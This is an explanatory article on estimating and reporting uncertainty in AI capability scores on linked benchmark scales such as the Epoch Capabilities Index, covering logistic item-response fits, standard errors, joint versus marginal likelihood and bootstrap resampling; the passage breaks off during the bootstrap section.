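# Estimating and reporting uncertainty in AI capability scores on linked benchmark scales

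## Linked capability scales and what an interval on them means

A linked capability scale puts AI models on one numerical line by combining their scores on many tests, including tests that only some of the models took. These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, usually giving a score between 0% and 100%. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes and updates. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks and is used to compare models over periods too long for any single benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, November 2026) reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

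Each of these numbers is an estimate with an interval around it. For o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, Epoch AI at one time reported a score of 142.67, with a 90% interval from 140.92 to 143.72. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) has since replaced the least-squares fit behind such intervals with a Bayesian model. Under either method, many things could have come out differently, and the interval's meaning depends on which of them it accounts for.

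### From many benchmarks to one scale

Epoch AI estimates that within one to three years the best models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, which then no longer separates them. This is called saturation. A benchmark also fails to separate models that all score near zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, points out that OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. On WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, o1 and its successor o3 would probably both get nearly everything right.

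The way around this is to use models that were tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose models A and B were tested on an old benchmark, and B and C on a new one. If B scored 90% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new, the new one is harder, and B's two scores give some idea of how much harder. C's score on the new benchmark then gives some idea of where C stands relative to A, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about four fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score.

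The link between scores and the scale is a logistic curve, borrowed from item response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles), which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

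| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points from an expected 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Slopes differ largely because benchmarks differ in how much their questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark with questions of nearly equal difficulty is sensitive in a narrow range of capability. A wider spread of difficulties covers a wider range, but with more noise because there are few questions at each level.

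The slope also converts errors in a score into errors in a capability. Near an expected score p, one capability point changes the score by about α·p(1 − p). At p = 50% that is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. Taken alone, a score 3 percentage points too high would therefore overestimate a model's capability by about 1.5 points on WeirdML and 0.6 on ARC-AGI. Close to the ceiling, the same error in score produces a much larger error in capability, and this loss of precision is what saturation means in terms of the equation. If a model's expected score on ARC-AGI is 95% and it happens to get 98%, the error in capability is 4.5 points.

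The equation does not fix the scale's origin or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves each difference C_m − D_b unchanged, and halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope leaves each product of slope and difference unchanged. Neither change affects the expected scores, so researchers have to choose the origin and unit because no amount of data can determine them. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI instead fixes the scores of two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither has an interval.

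Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 has meaning only relative to other scores on the scale. It is higher than GPT-5's by 1.2 times the distance between the two reference models. As a rough guide to size, Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon" from the research organisation METR, which measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete.

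### Where the error comes from

The equation gives an expected score, which will differ from the score in the table. The resulting capability estimate has at least six sources of error, and repeated runs of the same model deal directly with only one of them.

Part of the variance in a model's score comes from randomness between runs. A language model's output is partly random, so a model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and averaging 16 independent runs cuts this part of the variance to a sixteenth. The reduction matters more when that part is large. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model's five attempts either all passed or all failed on about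 80% of the problems.

A score is also uncertain because a benchmark has a finite number of questions. With different but equally good questions, a model would have done somewhat better or worse. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if neither model's answers vary from run to run, this is hardly evidence that the second is better, because the number right has a standard deviation of about 5 over different draws of 100 questions.

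Both parts fit in one formula. Write B for the variance, from question to question, of the model's chance of success; W for the average run-to-run variance on a single question; N for the number of questions and R for the number of runs of each. Then

variance of the score = (B + W/R)/N

More runs shrink W/R towards zero but don't change B/N. For Zhou and colleagues' median model, B was about three times W, so even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14%. The largest reduction for any model would have been 23%. These figures come from one benchmark, at a setting that keeps the models' randomness fairly low. More runs would narrow the interval by a larger percentage on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

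Averaging over runs also helps more when comparing two models on the same questions. A hard question is usually hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels in the difference between their scores. Wang finds that run-to-run noise then typically makes up most of the remaining noise. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, comparing the two models question by question reduces the standard error of the difference from 6 percentage points to 4, and averaging over runs as well reduces it to 1 or 2.

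A linked scale gets some of this benefit. If a benchmark's questions happen to be hard, every model that took it scores lower, and the fit accounts for this with a higher D_b. But the questions can also happen to suit one model in particular, and two models with no benchmark in common have no shared questions whose effects could cancel.

The unevenness of models probably matters more. A model can reliably do better or worse on one benchmark than its general level predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software. They also found that several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher. Epoch AI's ECI documentation describes a similar pattern for mathematics, where an LLM can perform like a model of general capability 160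 and still have an ECI of only 155 because it does less well on other benchmarks. Running such a model again reproduces the deviation. Only scores on other kinds of benchmark dilute it, and a model can enter the index with as few as four scores.

Each benchmark's difficulty (D_b) and slope (α_b) are also uncertain, and an error in either affects the capability estimate of every model tested on that benchmark. The problem is worst for new, hard benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to zero. Two entries in Epoch AI's data show how sensitive the estimates can be. GPT-5 mini, with a capability of 142.0, scored 19% on FrontierMath, and GPT-5 nano, with a capability of 138.8, scored 8%. If these were the only scores and both capabilities were exact, the equation would give FrontierMath a slope of 0.31 and a difficulty of 146.6. If GPT-5 nano had scored 11% instead, the slope would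 be 0.20 and the difficulty 149.1.

The real index is based on more than two scores, but Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a similar reason. More runs reduce this error only to the extent that run-to-run noise caused it. Adding models that score in the middle of the benchmark's range helps more.

Scores also come from different evaluators, who use different prompts and scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools and feeds results back to it). Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs and attributes the gap to evaluation settings. More runs would reduce the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score but would not close the gap. Settings can also push a score below the 25% expected from guessing on these four-option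 questions. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs because it often failed to give its answer in the required format. Developers may also publish only their more flattering results, a problem that Epoch AI tries to limit by doing its own runs and using independent leaderboards.

Finally, the scale depends on which benchmarks were chosen. The ECI leaves out benchmarks that rank models by head-to-head contests, since its equation needs scores between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning; a set with more image tasks would presumably have given Gemini models higher scores and Claude models lower ones. They also note that, because the method uses whole-benchmark scores, splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately roughly doubles the weight of its questions without adding any data.

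### New runs, new questions or new benchmarks

The *standard error* of an estimate is its estimated standard deviation over repetitions of the data collection. A *confidence interval* is a range made by a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of such repetitions, which is 90% for a 90% interval. When the estimate varies roughly as a normal distribution, the 90% interval extends about 1.64 standard errors to either side. Epoch AI's error bars on single benchmarks extend one standard error each way, so they are roughly 68% intervals.

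A *credible interval* is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. The posterior gives the probability of each possible value after combining the data with a statistical model and priors, which are assumptions about likely values made before seeing the data. Epoch AI now publishes credible intervals that run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A reader who accepts the model and the priors can say that a capability has a 90% probability of lying in the range. The 90% in a confidence interval describes how often the procedure would produce a range containing the true value over many repetitions, so it doesn't support the same statement about any one range.

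Both earlier definitions involve repetitions but leave open what is repeated. One could run the models again on the same questions, write new questions of the same kind, or assemble different benchmarks altogether. Each choice gives a substantially different interval from the same data. Zhou and colleagues had 495 results per model, from five runs on each of 99 problems. Treating these as 495 independent trials gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on those same 99 problems. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking were too close to separate.

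The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has named the two targets. According to Executive Gov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, over a wider population of similar questions.

On a linked scale, repetition with new benchmarks matters most, because the score is supposed to describe general capability rather than performance on a particular list of tests. If a model is unusually good at coding, that advantage persists across new runs or new questions on the same benchmarks, so it is part of the true value the interval should contain. If the benchmarks change too, the advantage is partly luck, because another list might have included less coding, so the interval should be wider.

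A Bayesian analysis still requires this choice, which the analyst makes by deciding what the statistical model treats as noise. In the statistical model that Epoch AI now uses, each score varies around its expected value by an amount specific to the benchmark. This variation includes randomness between runs, the chance selection of questions, AI models' uneven abilities and the effects of unusual prompts. An AI model's particular strengths are therefore treated as chance deviations, so the interval is closer to the "new benchmarks" reading than to the "new runs" reading.

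Even so, it is hard to say which population the new benchmarks would come from. Zhou and colleagues admit a similar difficulty with their programming problems, which they selected by publication date rather than sampling from a defined pool. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, which is sensible for building an index but does not produce a random sample. An interval on the ECI can at best account for other benchmarks of the kind people already build and Epoch AI would accept, and not for work that nobody has yet turned into a test.

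## Fitting all models and benchmarks at once, and the standard errors this yields

Estimating a model's capability requires knowing how hard its benchmarks are, and the only evidence of their difficulty is how models of various capabilities did on them. Researchers therefore estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes in a joint fit. As a result, a model's score can change without any new data on that model, and Epoch AI warns that ECI values may shift slightly in this way. The standard error of one capability also has to allow for errors in all the other estimates.

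### The least-squares fit

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, a total of 255 unknowns. Fixing WinoGrande's slope and difficulty leaves 253 unknowns, with about five scores per unknown. The average benchmark has 35 scores, but the average model has only about seven, even after they dropped every model with three or fewer.

The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard optimisation routine then adjusts them all, in a few seconds, to make this quantity (the loss) as small as possible:

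loss = Σ (y_mb − μ_mb)² + penalty

Here y_mb is the score of model m on benchmark b, and μ_mb is the expected score from the logistic equation. The penalty grows with the squares of the parameters.

Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098, so the equation typically misses a score by about 10 percentage points. This seems to be the error on scores held out of the fit. The same table gives the AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalize each added parameter. Under their usual formulas, these imply a mean squared error of only about 0.0051, or a typical miss of 7 points. A gap like this is expected when 253 parameters are fitted to 1,324 scores.

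Minimising squared errors is also a form of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Suppose each score equals its expected value plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation s everywhere. With n scores,

log-likelihood = constant − n·ln(s) − Σ (y_mb − μ_mb)²/(2s²)

For any s, the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that maximise this expression also minimise the sum of squares. Least squares without the penalty is therefore maximum likelihood under independent, normal noise of equal variance.

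None of those three assumptions holds exactly. Noise isn't equal, because MMLU, a general-knowledge test, has about 16,000 questions while other benchmarks have far fewer, and because a model with an expected score of 98% can't score 10 points higher. Strengths aren't independent either, since a model that does unusually well on one coding benchmark will tend to do so on others. Ho and colleagues ran four normality tests on their residuals (the differences between actual and fitted values), and all but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected normality. That test is relatively insensitive to the tails, so a likely explanation is that a few residuals lie much further out than a normal distribution would predict. Such residuals have a large influence on a fit that minimizes squared errors.

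Adding the penalty λθ² to the loss for a parameter θ is equivalent to giving θ a normal prior centred on zero with variance s²/λ, because the negative logarithm of a normal density is a squared term plus a constant. The penalised fit therefore maximises the posterior instead of the likelihood. Ho and colleagues report a penalty strength of 0.1 but do not say which parameters it applies to or how they scale it against the squared errors, so the width of the implied prior is unknown.

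A penalty keeps the capability estimates in a fit like this finite. Without one, a model that scored 100% on every benchmark it took would have an infinite estimated capability, since a higher value would always fit slightly better. Psychometricians sometimes limit the size of the parameters for the same reason, as *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) explains. The disadvantage is that a penalty also shrinks estimates that would have been finite without it.

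### Standard errors from curvature

We can estimate a standard error from the shape of the log-likelihood around its peak. If the log-likelihood falls steeply on either side, even nearby values of the parameter fit the data much worse, so the estimate is precise. A flat peak means a wide range of values fits almost equally well. The Fisher information measures this curvature, and for a single parameter the standard error is approximately one divided by the square root of the information.

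Take one model's capability C, and treat the difficulties and slopes of its benchmarks as known for now. A score is informative about C if the expected score changes quickly with C and the noise is small:

information about C = Σ_b (change in μ_b per point of C)²/(noise variance on b)

The change in μ_b per point is α_b·μ_b(1 − μ_b), as before. For the noise, a more realistic choice than a constant is a standard deviation of 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), the form that Epoch AI now uses. It equals s at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. One factor of μ(1 − μ) then cancels:

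information from benchmark b = α_b²·μ_b(1 − μ_b)/(4s²)

This expression counts only the information in a score's expected value and omits any that the amount of scatter might add. With s = 0.10, in line with the typical miss of 10 points above, it equals 25·α²μ(1 − μ). A single right-or-wrong question with the same slope and difficulty contributes α²μ(1 − μ). One benchmark score therefore carries about as much information as 25 such questions, even if the benchmark has thousands, because most of the noise at this level comes from sources that more questions would not remove.

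For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 145.4 has an expected score of 50% on both. ARC-AGI contributes 0.21² × 0.25/0.04 = 0.276 and WeirdML contributes 0.08² × 0.25/0.04 = 0.040. The total is 0.316, so the standard error is 1/√0.316, or about 1.8 points. The table repeats the calculation for two stronger models, the second at Claude Fable 5.2's level.

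| | Capability 145.4 | Capability 160 | Capability 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score on WeirdML | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| Expected score on ARC-AGI | 50% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Standard error from WeirdML alone | 5.0 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| Standard error from ARC-AGI alone | 1.9 | 4.6 | 19 |
| Standard error from both | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| From both, with noise of 0.10 at every score | 1.8 | 5.9 | 15 |

ARC-AGI's steep slope makes it almost seven times as informative as WeirdML for a model whose capability matches ARC-AGI's difficulty. This advantage disappears at a capability of about 163, and at 174 nearly all the information comes from WeirdML.

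The last row uses the equal noise that least squares assumes. This makes no difference for a model in the middle of both benchmarks, but it almost doubles the standard error for a model at 174. The precision of a frontier model's capability score therefore depends heavily on how much noise the analyst expects in benchmark scores near the ceiling, where they have little room to vary. It also depends on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicts benchmark scores about as well as the logistic curve. With the straight line, an expected score of 100% gives no information about how far the model's capability exceeds the level needed to reach it.

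Information adds across benchmarks, so more scores help if they are in the right range. Epoch AI's earlier 90% interval for o1 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.85. The formula gives that standard error when the information is 1.4, which would take five benchmarks with ARC-AGI's slope, all centred on o1's capability.

The table can also be used to check how a penalty affects standard errors. If the penalty is equivalent to a prior with a standard deviation of 8 ECI points, a model's true capability is 20 points above the prior's centre, and the data alone give a standard error of 3.6, then the penalised estimate will on average be 3.4 points too low. The curvature of the penalised loss gives a standard error of 3.3, which is smaller than 3.6 because it treats the prior as extra data. A nominal 90% interval based on this estimate and standard error would contain the true capability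 only about 75% of the time. The problem is worst for frontier models because they are far from the centre and have many scores near the ceiling.

### When the benchmark parameters are uncertain too

Examiners in educational testing commonly treat difficulties and slopes as known. *Item Response Theory*, a review by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), describes how they can first estimate the properties of the questions and then hold them fixed while scoring people. This works well if thousands of people have answered each question. With 35 scores per benchmark, the errors in difficulty and slope are too large to ignore.

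The full information matrix takes them into account. It has a row and a column for every parameter in the fit. The diagonal entries give the information about each parameter with all the others held fixed, and the off-diagonal entries reflect how far a change in one parameter can make up for a change in another. Write I_CC for the diagonal entry for one capability, I_ββ for the block covering all the other parameters and I_Cβ for the entries connecting the two (I_βC is the same entries as a column). Then

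variance of C = 1/(I_CC − I_Cβ·I_ββ⁻¹·I_βC)

The subtracted term cannot be negative, so freeing the other parameters cannot reduce the variance. The inverse exists only once the researcher fixes the scale's origin and unit.

A profile likelihood can also estimate the uncertainty in C without a matrix. The researcher fixes C at a chosen value, refits everything else, records the best log-likelihood, and repeats this for other values of C. The values whose log-likelihood is within 1.35 of the maximum form an approximate 90% interval. Close to the maximum, the profile agrees with the matrix, but its interval can be lopsided. A lopsided interval suits a model that saturates the benchmarks, because its scores are good evidence that it is not weak but poor evidence of how strong it is.

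The choice can matter a lot for new, hard benchmarks. For example, a benchmark might have a slope of 0.21 and scores from 20 models whose capabilities are known exactly. Ten of the models are 15 points below the benchmark's difficulty and ten are 10 points below, so their expected scores are 4% and 11%. The standard error of the difficulty is 0.8 points if the slope is known, but 4.2 points if the slope also has to be estimated, because a steep benchmark that is slightly too hard for these models would give nearly the same low scores as a shallow one that is much too hard.

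Suppose a stronger model scores 50% on this benchmark and has no other scores. Its capability estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points if the difficulty and slope are held fixed at their estimates, and 4.6 points if they are allowed to vary. If ten of the 20 earlier models had been 5 points below the difficulty and the other ten 5 points above, the standard error of the difficulty would have been 0.5 whether or not the slope was known, and the new model's standard error would have been 2.0.

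In the real index, models have several scores and benchmarks are at different stages, so the effect will usually be smaller than in this example, but it is not negligible. Epoch AI found that capability, difficulty and slope were so strongly correlated in its Bayesian fit that a standard sampling method needed about 12,000 draws per chain, and Epoch added a preliminary step to estimate the correlations.

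Even the full matrix relies on an assumption that item response theory calls local independence. Under this assumption, once a model's capability is known, doing better than expected on one benchmark doesn't help predict how it will do on another. Models with a particular strength violate this. If a model's deviations on four equally informative benchmarks had pairwise correlations of 0.3, the true standard error would be 38% larger than the calculated one.

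### Too few scores per model

Curvature describes how much an estimate would vary, but not whether it would vary around the true value. Bias of this kind has been a concern with joint maximum likelihood since Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published an example in 1948.

Suppose someone measures each of many objects twice with the same instrument to estimate the variance v of the instrument's errors. The maximum likelihood estimate of each object's size is the average of its two measurements, and the estimate of v comes from the scatter around those averages. This scatter is too small because each average is usually closer to the two measurements than the true size is. The estimate of v converges to v/2 even as the number of objects grows, because each new object adds one unknown size along with its two measurements. Statisticians call such unknowns *incidental parameters*.

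*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) attributes this problem to the statistical model rather than to maximum likelihood. It argues that the model is ill-defined, since v is the variation around the sizes that the analyst treats as incidental. On that view, a method that did produce a consistent estimate here would be suspect. This is a reasonable objection to using the example as a case against maximum likelihood in general, but the estimate of v is still wrong by a factor of two.

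In a linked capability scale, the incidental parameters are the capabilities, because each new model adds a few scores and one more parameter to estimate. The simplest effect of these extra parameters is that the noise is easy to underestimate. In Ho and colleagues' fit, dividing the sum of squared errors by the number of scores, 1,324, would make the noise variance about a fifth too low and standard errors based on it about 10% too small. The usual remedy is to subtract the number of parameters from the number of scores and divide by the result, 1,071, which raises the estimated noise from 7 percentage points to 8.

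Difficulties can be biased as well. On a test with two right-or-wrong questions, both with a slope of 1, joint maximum likelihood doubles the difference in difficulty, even with an unlimited number of people taking it. People who get both right or both wrong provide no evidence about which question is harder. The joint fit places everyone else midway between the two difficulties. If the true difference in difficulty is d, a share 1/(1 + e^(−d)) of these people get the easier question right. For someone midway between the questions, the equation gives the probability of getting the easier one right as 1/(1 + e^(−d̂/2)), where d̂ is the estimated difference. The fit makes this probability equal to the share, so d̂ = 2d.

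This test is an instance of the Rasch model, in which all questions have the same slope. Haberman's *Asymptotic Limits of Item Parameters in Joint Maximum-Likelihood Estimation* (2008) develops ways to calculate the values that the difficulty estimates approach in that model. The distortion shrinks quickly as tests get longer. A common correction for a test of K questions is to multiply the estimated difficulties, measured from their average, by (K − 1)/K, which is a half for two questions and 0.99 for a hundred. In *JMLE is inconsistent!*, the makers of Winsteps, a program that uses joint maximum likelihood, accept that the method is inconsistent but maintain that the bias is unimportant for most datasets and easy to correct in the others. They have an interest in defending their product, but the size of the correction supports their claim for long tests.

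A linked scale with less noisy scores resembles a longer test. By the earlier calculation, a benchmark score with noise of 10 percentage points is equivalent to about 25 questions. Even the minimum of four scores would then correspond to a test of 100 questions, and the bias in the difficulties would be around 1%, much less than their standard errors. This estimate is rough because it uses a correction meant for equal slopes and assumes that the scores are not bunched near 0% or 100%.

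Joint maximum likelihood fails much more seriously if the model lets noise differ between benchmarks, as real noise surely does. The fit could then match one benchmark's scores exactly and shrink the noise estimate for that benchmark towards zero. The likelihood would grow without limit, and the "best" estimate would be a scale that copies that benchmark alone. Assuming equal noise across benchmarks prevents this but is unrealistic. Epoch AI's Bayesian model instead allows different noise levels but puts a prior on them.

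Estimating more abilities per model makes the shortage of scores worse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. Only 6% of its score table is filled, with about six scores per test-taker. That is about 1.5 scores per ability, and the same scores must also be used to estimate the benchmarks' parameters. Repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities. They produced the same four axes only after the researchers added two assumptions, one about the order of human skill levels and the other that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones.

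### When joint estimates become consistent, and the marginal alternative

An estimate is *consistent* if it approaches the true value as the amount of data grows. Joint maximum likelihood is inconsistent in the usual exam setting, where the number of people increases but the number of questions stays fixed. Shelby Haberman proved in 1977 that the joint estimates in the Rasch model are consistent if the numbers of people and questions both increase at suitable rates. *Joint and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation for the Rasch Model* (Haberman, 2004) considers realistic tests with a very large number of people and a fairly large number of questions.

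Later work covers conditions closer to those of a linked scale. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2017) establishes a form of consistency for models with several abilities and many missing responses, provided that the numbers of people and questions both increase and the size of the parameters is limited. According to the 2021 review by Chen and colleagues, the typical error in the question parameters shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller of the two numbers. If there are many more people than questions, the number of questions determines the accuracy.

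Consistency results for ever larger tables require the number of scores per AI model to grow. A table of benchmarks can expand for years without this happening, because evaluators mostly run new models on new benchmarks and rarely go back to test old models on them. Each model still ends up with a handful of scores, so the consistency results offer little reassurance. They do suggest running more benchmarks on each model instead of adding more models.

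*Marginal* maximum likelihood deals with the problem by no longer treating each capability as a separate unknown. It assumes that the capabilities come from a population with some distribution f, often a normal one, and averages over the possible values for each model m:

likelihood = Π_m ∫ [Π_b p(y_mb | C, D_b, α_b)] f(C) dC

The product inside the brackets is the probability of the model's scores if its capability is C. Integrating over C removes the capability from the list of unknowns. In Ho and colleagues' table, this would leave 76 unknowns (38 difficulties and 38 slopes) instead of 253, provided the mean and standard deviation of the population set the scale. New models add no unknowns to this list, so they do improve the estimates of difficulty and slope. The researcher then estimates each capability in a second step, by combining the model's scores with f.

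Chen and colleagues report that this has become the most common method for estimating question parameters, and that many statisticians consider random sampling from a population the sounder basis for inference. Its main disadvantage in psychometrics is that the integral is slow to compute when each person is described by many abilities, but this hardly matters when each AI model has a single capability.

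The assumption about the population matters more. Developers release better AI models every few months, so the models are not a random sample from a stable population, and readers of an index care about particular models, especially the newest. In the second step, f pulls each estimate towards the population mean, as the penalty does, though the data now determine how strongly. A record-setting model with few informative scores would be estimated too low on average.

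A standard way to soften this is *latent regression*, used in large school surveys such as PISA, which lets the population mean depend on known characteristics of the test-takers. For AI models, the obvious characteristic is the release date. A new model's estimate would be drawn towards what is typical for its date rather than towards the average of all models since 2023. But this would build a trend into the scale, and researchers use these scales to measure the trend. Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI both avoid assumptions about how capability changes over time, and in exchange they accept less stable estimates for models with few scores.

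As the number of models and the number of scores per model grow, the two likelihoods give nearly the same estimates. The choice between them would make little difference for models with twenty well-placed scores, but it matters for recently released models with four or five.

### Error bars from a 5% rise in the loss

Ho and colleagues compute the error bars on their capabilities and difficulties by shifting one parameter away from its estimate until the loss has risen by 5%, rather than by using the information matrix or a profile likelihood. The size of that shift is the length of the bar. They do not state whether they refit the other parameters after each shift.

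If the other parameters are refitted as one is shifted, error bars that end where the loss has risen by 5% are profile likelihood intervals with an unusual threshold. Under equal normal noise, an approximate 90% interval ends where the sum of squares has risen by 2.71 times the noise variance. That is a rise of 0.25% if the variance is estimated as the loss divided by 1,071 and the penalty is ignored. The 5% threshold is 20 times as high. Because the loss rises with the square of the shift, the bars are about 4.5 times as long as those of a 90% interval and extend roughly seven standard errors to each side.

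If the other parameters stay fixed, a bar can be much shorter relative to the real uncertainty. The difficulty of the hard benchmark described earlier had a standard error of 0.8 with its slope fixed and 4.2 with its slope free. Seven times the smaller standard error is only about 1.4 times the larger one, which would correspond to about 84% coverage. The same 5% rule can therefore produce an interval that almost certainly contains the true value or one that misses it about one time in six.

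The length of each bar also depends on data unrelated to its parameter. Suppose Ho and colleagues doubled their table by adding other models and benchmarks, with the same average error per score. The total loss would double, and so would a 5% rise in it. If a model and the benchmarks it was tested on had no new scores, its bar would still become about 40% longer, even though its estimate would be no less certain.

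For strong models, an error bar may have no upper end. With a mean squared error of 0.0051, the total loss is about 6.7, so the 5% threshold is a rise of 0.34. For a model with seven scores in the middle of the range, reaching that threshold means moving all seven expected scores by about 22 percentage points. A model with four scores of 90% that the curve fits exactly can never reach it, because raising its capability without limit moves each expected score only from 90% to 100%, which adds 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 to the loss.

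Within a single figure, the error bars can still show which estimates the data constrain only weakly. Ho and colleagues use them this way to point out that difficulty estimates are much more uncertain for the newest benchmarks than for the others. The bars can't establish whether two models differ, because a 5% rise in the loss doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. Refitting the other parameters and lowering the threshold from 5% to about 0.25% would give approximate 90% intervals, provided the noise is independent and normal with equal variance.

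## Bootstrap resampling over benchmarks, models and scores

Standard errors from the information matrix depend on an assumed distribution for the noise. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores instead. The analyst draws scores at random with replacement to form a new dataset, so some scores appear two or three times and others not at all. Repeating the joint fit on hundreds of such datasets shows how much each capability estimate varies.

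For a linked capability scale, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a new table of scores from the original one, with replacement.
2. Fit all capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the new table. A score that came up twice counts twice in the sum of squared errors.
3. Rescale the results to the reference models. If c is a model's raw capability in this refit, its rescaled capability is 130 + 20·(c − c_Sonnet)/(c_GPT-5 − c_Sonnet), where c_Sonnet and c_GPT-5 are the raw capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.
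4. Store the capabilities and start again. After several hundred rounds, sort each model's stored values and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as its 90% interval.

Without step 3, part of the spread would come from the raw scale's arbitrary origin and unit, which can drift between refits. Rescaling removes that drift but passes the reference models' errors on to every other model. With 500 refits, the interval runs from about the 25th lowest value to about the 25th highest. Each end has a random error of about a tenth of the capability's standard error, which is too small to matter much.

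### What to draw

Step 1 can draw different units, and the choice decides which errors the interval includes.

| Unit drawn | Repetition it imitates | Errors it captures | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores from the whole table | Evaluators test a different selection of model–benchmark pairs | Chance deviations of single scores, and their effect on difficulties and slopes | Deviations that several scores share |
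| Each model's own scores | Every model takes as many tests as before, but a different mix | The same | The same |
| Whole benchmarks | Someone assembles a different list of benchmarks | The same, plus deviations that related models share on one benchmark | Strengths that extend over several related benchmarks |
| Whole models | Developers release a different set of models | Errors in difficulties and slopes that come from having few models | A model's own luck on its benchmarks |
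| Benchmarks and models together | Both lists change | All the captured errors above, some of them more than once | Strengths that extend over several related benchmarks |

For one model's score, drawing whole benchmarks comes closest to the "new benchmarks" reading of an interval. It also works well for comparing related models. Several Claude models, for instance, score lower than predicted on GeoBench, so much of that effect cancels when comparing two of them. Drawing whole benchmarks preserves this because each refit includes or omits GeoBench for both models. With single scores, many refits keep GeoBench for one model and drop it for the other, which makes the difference between them look less certain than it is.

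Drawing whole benchmarks still assumes that each one is a separate piece of evidence. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a list generated from the index's current configuration, has 59 entries, compared with 41 in the Overview. Four of them are old and new versions of FrontierMath tiers 1–3 and of tier 4. A model that is good at this kind of mathematics will probably do well on all four, so it would be better to draw them as one block. The same applies to models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* enters each thinking-effort setting of a model as its own test-taker, and drawing these settings independently would overstate the number of separate models.

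Bootstrap resampling cannot detect bias in how the scores were selected. When a model has results under several evaluation settings, Ho and colleagues keep the highest. If two settings are equally good and each result has independent noise of 3 percentage points, the higher result is on average 1.7 points too high. Every refit that includes this score uses the same inflated value, so the spread of the refitted estimates does not reflect the bias.

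### Crossed rows and columns

Repeated runs of a question are a *nested* design, because each run belongs to exactly one question. In nested data it is enough to resample the outermost unit, which here is the question. Engineers at the job site Indeed simulated this case with 200 questions and five runs of each. When they resampled whole questions, keeping all five runs together, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy in 95.2% of trials. When they also resampled the runs within each question, coverage rose to 98.9% and the intervals became 31% wider, because the second resampling counts the run-to-run noise again.

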